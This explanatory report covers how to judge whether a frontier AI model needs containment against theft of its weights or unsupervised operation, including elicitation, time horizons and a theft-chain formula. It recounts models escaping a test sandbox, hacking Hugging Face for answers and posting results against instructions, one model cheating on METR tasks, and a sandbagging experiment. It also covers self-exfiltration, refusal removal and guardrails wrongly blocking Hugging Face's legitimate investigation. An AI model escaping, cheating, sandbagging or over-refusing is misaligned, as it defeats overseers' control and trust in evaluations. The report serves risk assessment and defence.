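# Deciding whether an AI model must be contained: the danger if it is stolen or runs unsupervised in a data centre

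## The two questions behind a containment decision

A containment decision determines where a developer stores an AI model, who may use it, and what the model can access while it runs. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic face this decision for each powerful model before public release, before their own staff start using it (called internal deployment), and sometimes during training. The decision rests on two hypothetical cases. In one, a hostile party steals the model. In the other, the model runs unsupervised in a data centre, a building full of the specialised computers that such models need.

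By late 2026, people inside the largest companies were arguing about this. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described unreleased models far more powerful than anything the two companies had put on sale, and an argument over whether to reserve future models for internal use or stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That is right, because thieves can take a model that no customer has ever used, and a model can do damage from the company's own computers.

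### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts each weight to improve the model's predictions. After training, the weights stay fixed. When somebody types a request, software turns the text into numbers, combines these with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

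Whatever the model has learned about chemistry or computer code is in the weights, so an exact copy can do what the original can. Whoever has the copy still needs enough suitable computers, software that fits the model's design, and any tools the developer had connected to it, such as a web browser or a place to run code. These are real obstacles, but they are small compared with training the model. According to HuffPost Greece's *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, building the most advanced systems takes vast computing infrastructure, specialist staff and billions of dollars, and a thief would gain much of the value without that investment.

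The field's word for copying weights out without permission is exfiltration, and the culprit may be an outsider, an employee or the model itself. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) mentions two routes for outside hackers, a cyberattack and physical access to the machines. Exfiltration differs from most theft in that the original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice. Nor can the owner get the copy back. (Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. For these open-weight models the question of theft no longer arises.)

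Most of the measures that make a commercial model reasonably safe to use are not in the weights at all.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | Its effect on a thief with a copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters on requests and answers | Separate software on the developer's servers | None |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer's logs and staff | None; the developer cannot see the thief's computers |
| Account bans and identity checks | The developer's customer systems | None; the thief needs no account |
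| Refusal training | The weights | The model refuses at first, until the thief retrains it |

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the weights, so a stolen copy will also refuse at first. But anyone with the weights, including a thief, can train the model further on harmful requests paired with compliant answers until it complies. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training.

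Researchers often test "helpful-only" variants of models, which lack the public product's guardrails, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic separately assesses a variant with reduced refusals. These variants suggest that refusals should not be treated as a fixed part of a model. They are poor evidence of how hard it would be for a thief to remove refusals, because a thief may lack a developer's data and staff. Anyone judging the theft case should still assume that the thief has all of the model's abilities and that none of the safeguards in the table will last.

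### How theft differs from unsupervised operation

The danger of theft depends on who could plausibly get the weights, what they would want to do, and how much the model would add to what they can already do. The model's good behaviour does little to reduce this danger, because a perfectly obedient model would also follow a thief's instructions.

Unsupervised operation means that the model runs without people or monitoring systems that can notice what it does and stop it. This can be dangerous even if nobody has bad intentions. The danger depends on whether the model keeps to the task and limits people gave it or goes past them by breaking into other systems, acquiring more computing power, copying itself or tampering with the work around it. An assessor has to look at the model's tendencies as well as its abilities, because a model that could do these things but reliably does not would pass.

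The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction, listing biological weapons and cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

A model can be much more dangerous in one of these situations than in the other. A hypothetical model that gives expert help with dangerous viruses but can't stay on task for more than an hour could be very dangerous in the hands of a terrorist group, but would probably stall if left running alone. Another might know no more biology than a textbook but be able to work for weeks, break into badly defended computers, and sometimes ignore instructions that keep it from reaching a goal. The main worry with that model is what it would do unsupervised. Most abilities that make a model dangerous when it runs alone also make it worth stealing, since a thief can use skills such as breaking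 into computers too. Abilities that make a model worth stealing are less likely to make it dangerous when it runs alone.

OpenAI's disclosures of July 2026 show that a model's own conduct can cause trouble even when nobody has stolen it. According to Transformer, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, together with a more capable unreleased model, cheated on a test of hacking ability. They escaped the isolated environment that OpenAI had built for the test and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI tools and data, including the answers to the test. A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it had pulled back another unreleased model, which had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Both episodes show that an instruction and an isolated environment can fail together, though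 neither came close to a catastrophe or shows what the models would have done if left unsupervised for weeks.

A lapse in supervision is also plausible. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, thezvi notes that the company listed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) with access to sensitive resources.

A model can end up running unsupervised either outside the developer's systems or inside them. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 has separate headings for "Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", where the model copies itself out and runs somewhere else, and "Persistent rogue internal deployment", where it keeps running inside the developer's own systems without authorisation. Strong security around the weights helps against a thief and against a model that copies itself out, but not against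 a model that stays inside and misuses access it already has. For that, the developer needs monitoring, narrow permissions and a dependable way to shut the model down.

A stolen model may raise both dangers at once. The thief has little reason to build the monitoring that the developer had, and retraining the model to comply may also weaken whatever kept its behaviour within bounds. If a criminal group uses a stolen model for fraud and leaves it running, the model is unsupervised in a data centre that the developer cannot reach. Misuse of a running model can also lead to theft. Transformer raises the possibility that a malicious employee hijacks a well-behaved model and has it hand over its own weights to a foreign government.

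### Catastrophic harm and existential threat

Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic damage. The exact threshold varies between laws and company policies. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that a safety bill proposed by Anthropic would start to apply at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An existential threat is one that could cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control over its future.

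About eight billion people are alive, so extinction would mean some 160 million times as many deaths as the bill's starting point. Societies have recovered from pandemics and wars that killed millions, but they could not recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control.

Most frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which capabilities require which safeguards, set their thresholds at catastrophic harm. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic defined sabotage by the model as conduct that raises the risk of "future catastrophic outcomes". But for the later and more capable Claude Mythos Preview, it wrote of "future significantly harmful outcomes", which also covers less severe harm.

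A person who calls a model a possible existential threat is making a stronger claim than the thresholds require. Every existential harm is also catastrophic, so anyone who cannot rule out existential harm cannot rule out catastrophic harm either. But a model with no believable way of causing extinction might still help somebody kill a hundred thousand people, and it would then need strong protection. Assessors who disagree about extinction, as many will, can therefore often still agree on what to do with the model.

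Anthropic's proposed bill applies from 50 deaths upwards, so it also covers the "existential risks to humanity" that the company listed in the prospectus for its share sale. The bill and the prospectus are therefore less at odds than they seem, though Tom's Hardware finds the combination ironic.

### What the word "possible" means

The judgement is about what could happen if somebody stole the model or if it ran unsupervised. It does not cover how likely either event is. A model can therefore be judged a possible catastrophic threat while it runs on well-guarded computers, does useful work and harms nobody.

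For theft, the relation is a simple product:

chance of catastrophe through theft = chance of theft × chance of catastrophe once the model is stolen

Suppose, with invented numbers, that theft would lead to catastrophe one time in ten, and that the chance of theft under present security is one in twenty. The overall chance of catastrophe from theft is then 0.5%. If better security cuts the chance of theft to one in two hundred, the overall chance falls to 0.05%. Containment lowers the chance of theft, but the chance of catastrophe if theft happens, which is what the conditional judgement concerns, is still one in ten.

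An assessor who doesn't keep the factors separate can easily reason in a circle, by judging that a model poses little danger because the company protects it well and then concluding that it needs little protection. The existing protections belong in a later step, when somebody checks whether they are good enough.

"Possible" also sets a low standard of evidence, which is met whenever the assessor has not been able to rule the harm out. Developers already act on this standard. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models released in 2025 because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would. The standard needs a minimum requirement, because almost any harm can be imagined. A sensible one is that somebody can describe the route to the harm step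 by step, and that tests have not ruled out any of the steps.

### Containment and security

Anthropic used the word "containment" in the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, to cover both theft by people and the risk of a model copying itself to outside systems. But nearly all the measures at ASL-3, the third step of the company's AI Safety Level scale, were aimed at human attackers. They included central storage for sensitive weights, access through managed interfaces instead of direct downloads, and controls that need more than one person's approval. Some of these would also hinder a model, since a program without direct access to the weights cannot easily copy them.

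When Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2024, it used the term "security" instead. The company would now ask whether its measures gave strong protection against attempts by most attackers to steal the weights. It listed these attackers as activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that do not single out the company. The list did not include the model itself, so the security standard no longer covered self-exfiltration, although Anthropic's later risk reports discuss it at some length. A reader of any company's policy should therefore check whether "security" extends to the model's own conduct. The older, wider sense of containment is more useful for this decision because it includes limits on what a model can reach while it runs.

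### Public statements that come close

The full judgement is that a named model could be an existential threat both if it is stolen and if it is left to run unsupervised. Several public statements come close, but each is missing part of this.

The unnamed people who spoke to Mills had particular unreleased models in mind and doubted that anyone could release them safely, but their worry was about release and control in general. In September 2026, a former Anthropic employee warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and current staff agreed (Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). This warning is existential, but it concerns the direction of the technology as a whole.

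The closest statement on theft comes from security assessments that the *Financial Times* described in December 2026. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, and warned of potentially catastrophic misuse. Reuters could not verify the report, which does not mention existential harm. Daily Sabah also reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned that same day against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, but he did not single out a model. Anthropic's risk reports do examine named models. The one on Claude Opus 4.6 covers sabotage by the model and, separately, risks from automated research and development, but its definition of sabotage refers to catastrophic outcomes,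 not existential ones.

The assessor first measures what the model can do without its safeguards, then considers separately the danger if it is stolen and the danger if it runs unsupervised. From this, the assessor estimates the security level the model needs and compares it with what company frameworks and the law require, and with the protection already in place. After that comparison, the developer decides how strictly to contain the model.

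## Measuring what the model can do without its safeguards

A thief would have the model without filters or monitoring and could soon train away its refusals. To inform a containment decision, testers therefore try to draw out the most the model can do, using good prompts, tools, further training and plenty of computing power, a process called elicitation. If they do it badly, the model looks weaker than it is, and the developer may protect it too lightly. Testing the public product is not a substitute, because it shows only how much harm a customer could do despite the developer's safeguards.

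### Matching the test to the hypothetical case

A model that refuses to help with a step in making a weapon scores zero on that step, just as it would if it didn't know how to do it. Testers therefore need a version that doesn't refuse. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, access to a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation. METR (2026) also had access to the finished model and the raw chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. But METR used the model through OpenAI's interface, and its list of what OpenAI provided includes no means of training the model further, whereas a thief with the weights could train it on thousands of worked examples of breaking into computers.

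Testers should also match the computing power to the case they are testing. A criminal group that stole the model might rent a few dozen suitable chips for a month, while a state could run thousands of copies at once. To test unsupervised operation, testers should assume the model can use all the computing power in the data centre and the tools the developer has already connected. They also have to isolate the model properly, since models have reached the live internet during similar tests.

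### Choosing the version and the tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take human professionals 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and works alone. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

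AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a copy of the model saved during its development). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that simulation before. With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still finish at least three more attempts than the older one almost one time in five. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

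A thief would take the newest copy of the model, so testers should test that copy and repeat the tests when it changes. But thezvi notes, citing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, that when the company decides whether its own staff may start using a model, most or all of the evidence comes from older checkpoints.

A success rate of 3 in 10 also understates what a persistent attacker could do. If attempts are independent, five of them give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and spoil the next one.

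The choice of tasks can make a model look more or less capable than it is. AISI also uses short puzzles in which the model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The puzzles test skills one at a time, so they don't show whether a model can combine those skills in an attack. The 32-step simulation does test that, but it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, and leaves open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

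Failures also need careful interpretation. The earlier checkpoint failed Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the simulation and never reached the rest. The result therefore doesn't show that it couldn't attack such systems.

A model's ability in one field is also a poor guide to its ability in another. METR (2026) found that the tasks models can handle are 40 to 100 times shorter in operating a computer by sight than in software work, partly because models perceive images poorly. An assessor should therefore start from the steps that lead to the harm and look for tasks that resemble the hardest ones.

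### How much effort to put into elicitation

Measuring a model's abilities usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The testers first try the model on a small set of practice tasks and choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. They fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. Then they run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, check whether it had enough computing budget, and have people review suspicious successes.

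The budget alone can change the result. Testers count it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On its shorter hacking tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest of these tasks on every attempt. With the limit removed, it also solved the sixth every time.

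The network simulations allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. If a million tokens cost $10, for example, 100 million would cost $1,000. Many criminal groups could afford far more, so AISI's results are best read as a lower bound on what a thief could get from the model in the same simulation.

### Human baselines and time horizons

Testers need to compare a model with a person to say that it is good at something, and the right person depends on the question. A model that is worse than a professional virologist may look harmless in that comparison, yet it could still be far better than anything a terrorist group has. For theft, the useful baseline is what the thief could do without the model.

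METR compares tasks by how long skilled people take to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has an even chance of success. It measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model can run on its own. Models usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

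To calculate the horizon, METR records the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data as of October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes. The two horizons imply a β of about 0.6 and so a 40% chance of success on a 24-hour task.

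METR can't check that last prediction well, because it has few tasks that long. Of the 228 tasks in its current suite, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). Testers can place the horizon accurately only if the model fails enough of the tasks. When a model solves nearly all of them, curves with very different horizons fit the results about equally well. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

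The human times are uncertain too. METR's testers start each task with little background, so they probably take longer than a professional who already knows the project. METR also averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up and could make hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the 50% horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, but cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

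METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
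| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a sound measurement. But ignoring the cheating would be a mistake when deciding on containment. A model that breaks into the test's hidden files has shown some skill at getting around restrictions, even if it hasn't shown that it can do the task. That skill matters whether the model is stolen or runs unsupervised in a data centre.

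METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### The laboratory trial of novices

Computer tasks are a poor substitute for laboratory work, where a person can know every step and still contaminate the cells. The best public evidence on how much AI helps with laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The developers' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, were off.

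For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. Four people with AI access (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

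Some results favoured the AI group, which had more success growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further through the steps of most tasks. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The study is good evidence that a model can beat experts on written biology tests without turning beginners into competent laboratory workers.

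The trial isn't enough to clear a model from 2026. The participants used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. A determined group could put in much more effort, might include a trained biologist, and could connect the model to specialised tools. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

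The trial could also easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A negative result like this is less reassuring if the trial had little chance of detecting an effect. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking that the models are equally likely to double the odds or have no effect, and that the trial would wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. After a negative result from a trial with a 36% chance of detecting the effect, the assessor should still put the probability that the models double the odds at about 40%. If the chance of detection had been 90%, as the researchers had intended, that probability would fall below 10%.

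### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

Testers rule a danger in by showing that the model can do what the capability threshold describes, and one convincing success can be enough. To rule it out, they have to show that the model can't do some step that the harm requires, even with strong elicitation. This is harder, because a failure may only mean that the testers chose the wrong prompt or stopped too early. Even if a model fails all of ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at the 95% confidence level). After a hundred failures in a row, the limit is about 3%.

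Many models fall in between, and two cases show how developers have handled this. In May 2025, Anthropic published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) alongside Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under its ASL-3 standard. The ASL-3 threshold covered models that could substantially help people make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. But TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that the model had not technically passed the threshold, and that Anthropic could not rule out that it had. The company did rule out the need for protections stronger than ASL-3. It said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

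OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its frontier safety framework, for its forthcoming model Astra. The company based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert judgement, and SecurityBrief Asia quotes it as calling the evaluations preliminary. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

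On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed the danger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. It needs suitable tools and access, but no human directing it at every stage. If OpenAI had waited for this finding before acting, it would have spent 25 days treating a Critical model as High. The case doesn't prove that such suspicions are usually right, and Anthropic had still not settled the question about Opus 4 when it acted.

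Developers can also rule out new dangers by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model is no more capable than the most capable one the company had already assessed. This approach saves a lot of testing and works well if the earlier assessment was sound and the new model gets the same protection. If the developer missed a danger in the earlier assessment, it will miss it in the new one too.

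The wording of the threshold matters as much as the test. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give significant help to relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. When a developer says it has ruled out a danger, an assessor should check exactly which danger it means.

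### When tests stop being informative

Testers call a test saturated when the best models score so highly that the results no longer show which is better. If the tasks are realistic enough, high scores on a saturated test can still help show that a model is dangerous, but they can't rule out a danger because only a low score would suggest that the model lacks the ability being tested.

Anthropic has this problem with automated AI research. SiliconANGLE reports that the company's threshold is AI progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to speed it up. In August 2026 the company judged that it had not reached this point, but said it was less confident than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the reason, which is that the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Most of its tests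 of autonomy were already saturated when METR reviewed its February report. Anthropic had also surveyed staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and METR noted that one respondent had never directly given the answer that the report relied on.

One remedy is to build harder tests. In Anthropic's CoBench, a model must find the root cause of real problems that the company's staff had already solved. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. According to thezvi, Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview, and the company thinks 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. The scores are low enough that the test can still measure progress. But the 85% threshold is a judgement, and it can't yet be checked because nobody has seen a model that replaces the research staff.

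Models can soon score near the maximum on new tests. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI is now building simulations with active defenders. When a model scores near the maximum, estimates of its ability become very imprecise. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of task Astra can complete without writing out its reasoning, and can only place the 50% horizon, the length at which Astra succeeds half the time, between 8 minutes and an hour.

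A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it then does worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the test will understate its ability. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol often reason about the evaluation environment, but did not report sandbagging. In an Anthropic experiment that thezvi describes, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to chase high scores by any available means. It often cheated on a set of impossible programming problems, but cheated much less when the researchers presented the exercise as a test for cheating, often reasoning that it was expected not to cheat. The same model before this training showed no significant change. The experiment shows that how a model interprets a test can affect its score, but not that ordinary models hide their abilities, because it measured cheating in a deliberately distorted model.

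If a model may be holding back, testers can read its chain of thought for signs of this, train it further on the task with rewards for success, and compare its test scores with its everyday work inside the company. If a model writes excellent code for staff but fails an easier coding test, the result shouldn't count towards clearing it.

### Whether "cannot rule out" can justify anything

Critics can object that nobody can prove a model lacks dangerous capabilities. If a developer must contain every model whose danger it can't rule out, it can justify almost any restriction, and a cautious enough assessor will never clear any model. Saturated tests strengthen this objection because they make new models harder to clear, whatever those models can do.

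In practice, not every model has failed this standard. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models High, not Critical, and Anthropic ruled out the need for more than ASL-3 when it released Opus 4. The standard also requires a step-by-step description of how the harm would happen, which limits when "cannot rule out" can be used. A general worry that Astra might be dangerous in some way we haven't thought of doesn't meet this requirement, but the claim that it might be able to break into well-protected systems without guidance can, and further testing could confirm or refute that claim.

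The developer should also say in advance what result would clear the model. For hacking, it might require that the newest version, with refusals removed and a generous budget, fail all of a hundred attempts to break into a network with active defenders. Publishing this requirement before testing would stop an anxious assessor from demanding more tests indefinitely, and make it harder for a hurried developer to loosen the threshold after seeing the score.

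## Judging the danger if the model is stolen

Tests show what a model can do, but a theft leads to disaster only if several other things go wrong. Someone has to take the weights and be able to run them. The thief has to want to do serious harm, or be careless enough to cause it. The model has to supply something the thief lacked, such as expertise in virology, and the defences that usually limit such harm have to fail. A theft that doesn't meet all these conditions causes the developer a commercial loss but not a catastrophe.

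### The theft chain as a formula

A government and a terrorist group would do very different things with the same model, so the assessor works out the chance for each type of thief and adds the results:

chance of catastrophe through theft = sum, over types of thief, of (T × R × H × U × D)

| Term | Meaning | How well assessors can estimate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | Chance that this thief gets a copy of the weights | Fairly well for ordinary criminals, badly for states and insiders |
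| R | Chance that the thief can run the copy | Best of the five |
| H | Chance that the thief then attempts mass harm, or risks it through carelessness | Worst of the five for small groups |
| U | Chance that the model supplies what the thief lacked | Partly, from tests and trials |
| D | Chance that defences fail | Badly |

Each chance should be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. For example, few groups could run a very large model, but a group skilled enough to break into OpenAI almost certainly could, so R is close to one for that group. An assessor who forgets this will multiply five chances that are too low and underestimate the danger. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so if each of the five could be double or half the true value, the product could be wrong by a factor of 32 in either direction. The formula is therefore more useful for finding the step that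 matters most than for producing a precise figure.

The containment judgement concerns what could happen once a thief has the model, so the assessor sets T to one for each plausible thief and looks at the other four terms. One term close to zero is enough to clear the model for that thief. If there is even one thief for whom none of the four is close to zero, the model is a possible catastrophic threat.

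R is the easiest to estimate because anyone can look up the price of computing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one full-length attempt at its 32-step network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at list prices.

Refusals would not stop a thief for long either. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models. The word describes a model that someone has altered so that it stops refusing requests.

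H is much harder to estimate. Very few groups have ever tried to kill thousands of people indiscriminately, so there is almost no record to calculate a rate from. But some people are at least willing to play with the idea. Within a month of GPT-4's launch in 2023, someone had built ChaosGPT, a program that used the model to pursue the goal of destroying humanity. It made no progress, and its maker may not have been serious. In 2026, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company could see this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that it oversees, as CBS News points out, but it would not see a thief using a stolen copy in the same way.

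D is uncertain because nobody can rehearse a pandemic or a national power failure at full scale. AI also helps defenders, but a theft could leave them at a disadvantage, because the thief would have the strongest model without guardrails while many defenders would have only the restricted version. Hugging Face ran into such restrictions after OpenAI's escaped agents broke into its systems. It tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Claude Fable, but the models' guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

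### What each thief could do with a copy

| Thief | Computing power | Likely aims | Most plausible route to catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival state | Its own data centres, enough for thousands of copies | Catching up in AI, spying, military advantage | Automated AI research, or cyberattacks during a conflict |
| Criminal group | Rented or hijacked computers | Money | An attack that spreads further than intended, or resale of the model |
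| Terrorist group | A small number of rented computers | Mass killing, for some groups | A biological weapon |
| Dishonest employee | Very little | Money, ideology or escape from blackmail | Passing the model to someone else or publishing it |

A rival state could get the most out of a stolen model, but it has little reason to start a pandemic that would also kill its own people. Criminals depend on a working economy to pay them, and most would stop well short of destroying it. Some terrorists do want mass deaths. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI, gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 despite the cult's limited expertise. For a group like that, U is the term to examine most closely, because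 the group already has the will to do harm but lacks the skill.

Aum Shinrikyo probably could not have broken into a leading AI company. A similar group today would more likely get a copy of the model from another thief or from an employee, so the sum in the formula should cover everyone who might end up with it.

*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) reports a calculation by Nevo, whose team at RAND studied how to protect model weights. If 50 employees can read the weights, and the company is 98% sure of each one that they would never leak them, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. That leaves a 64% chance of a leak. Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people that well. The calculation assumes that employees act independently and that the company's 98% estimate is accurate, so the 64% is not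 a forecast, but it shows how quickly small doubts add up when many people have access.

An employee who publishes the weights does more damage than one who sells them to a single buyer. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about staff who believe everyone should have access to the technology, or that AI systems themselves should be free. In 2023, someone with access to Meta's Llama model put its weights online. The harm was small because Meta had been giving the weights to almost anyone who asked and planned to release them anyway. If a more dangerous model were leaked this way, every group in the table could download a copy, and the developer could not withdraw it.

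### Biological weapons

A pathogen can spread by itself, so a small group could cause a worldwide disaster with a single release. Vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop than a disease takes to spread. Nevo considered biology one of the most plausible routes to global harm, although he acknowledged that his work in biosecurity might bias him.

The evidence on U is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some AI systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. But in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, novices with AI did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than novices without it. That result is somewhat reassuring about untrained individuals, but it provides little evidence about a group with one competent biologist, who may need help only with the two or three steps outside their field.

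A model that helped such a group rebuild a known dangerous virus would clearly be a possible catastrophic threat. Existential harm requires much more. The Black Death killed about half of Europe's population, and Europe recovered. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach isolated communities and kill nearly everyone it infected, or several diseases would have to do so together. Hendrycks and colleagues mention mirror bacteria as a candidate. These are hypothetical organisms with reversed molecular structures that might escape the immune system. They would be extremely hard to make, and leading researchers have asked other scientists to stop working towards them.

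Assessors should ask separately whether the model can teach known methods and whether it can help experts solve unsolved problems. Good teaching could be enough to cause a catastrophe, but an existential threat through biology probably needs new science.

### Cyberattacks

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an attacker could make large numbers of internet-connected thermostats switch on and off every few minutes. The surges could burn out transformers that take years to replace. Attackers also benefit from slow repairs, because many power and water systems run old software that operators can't easily update without interrupting service.

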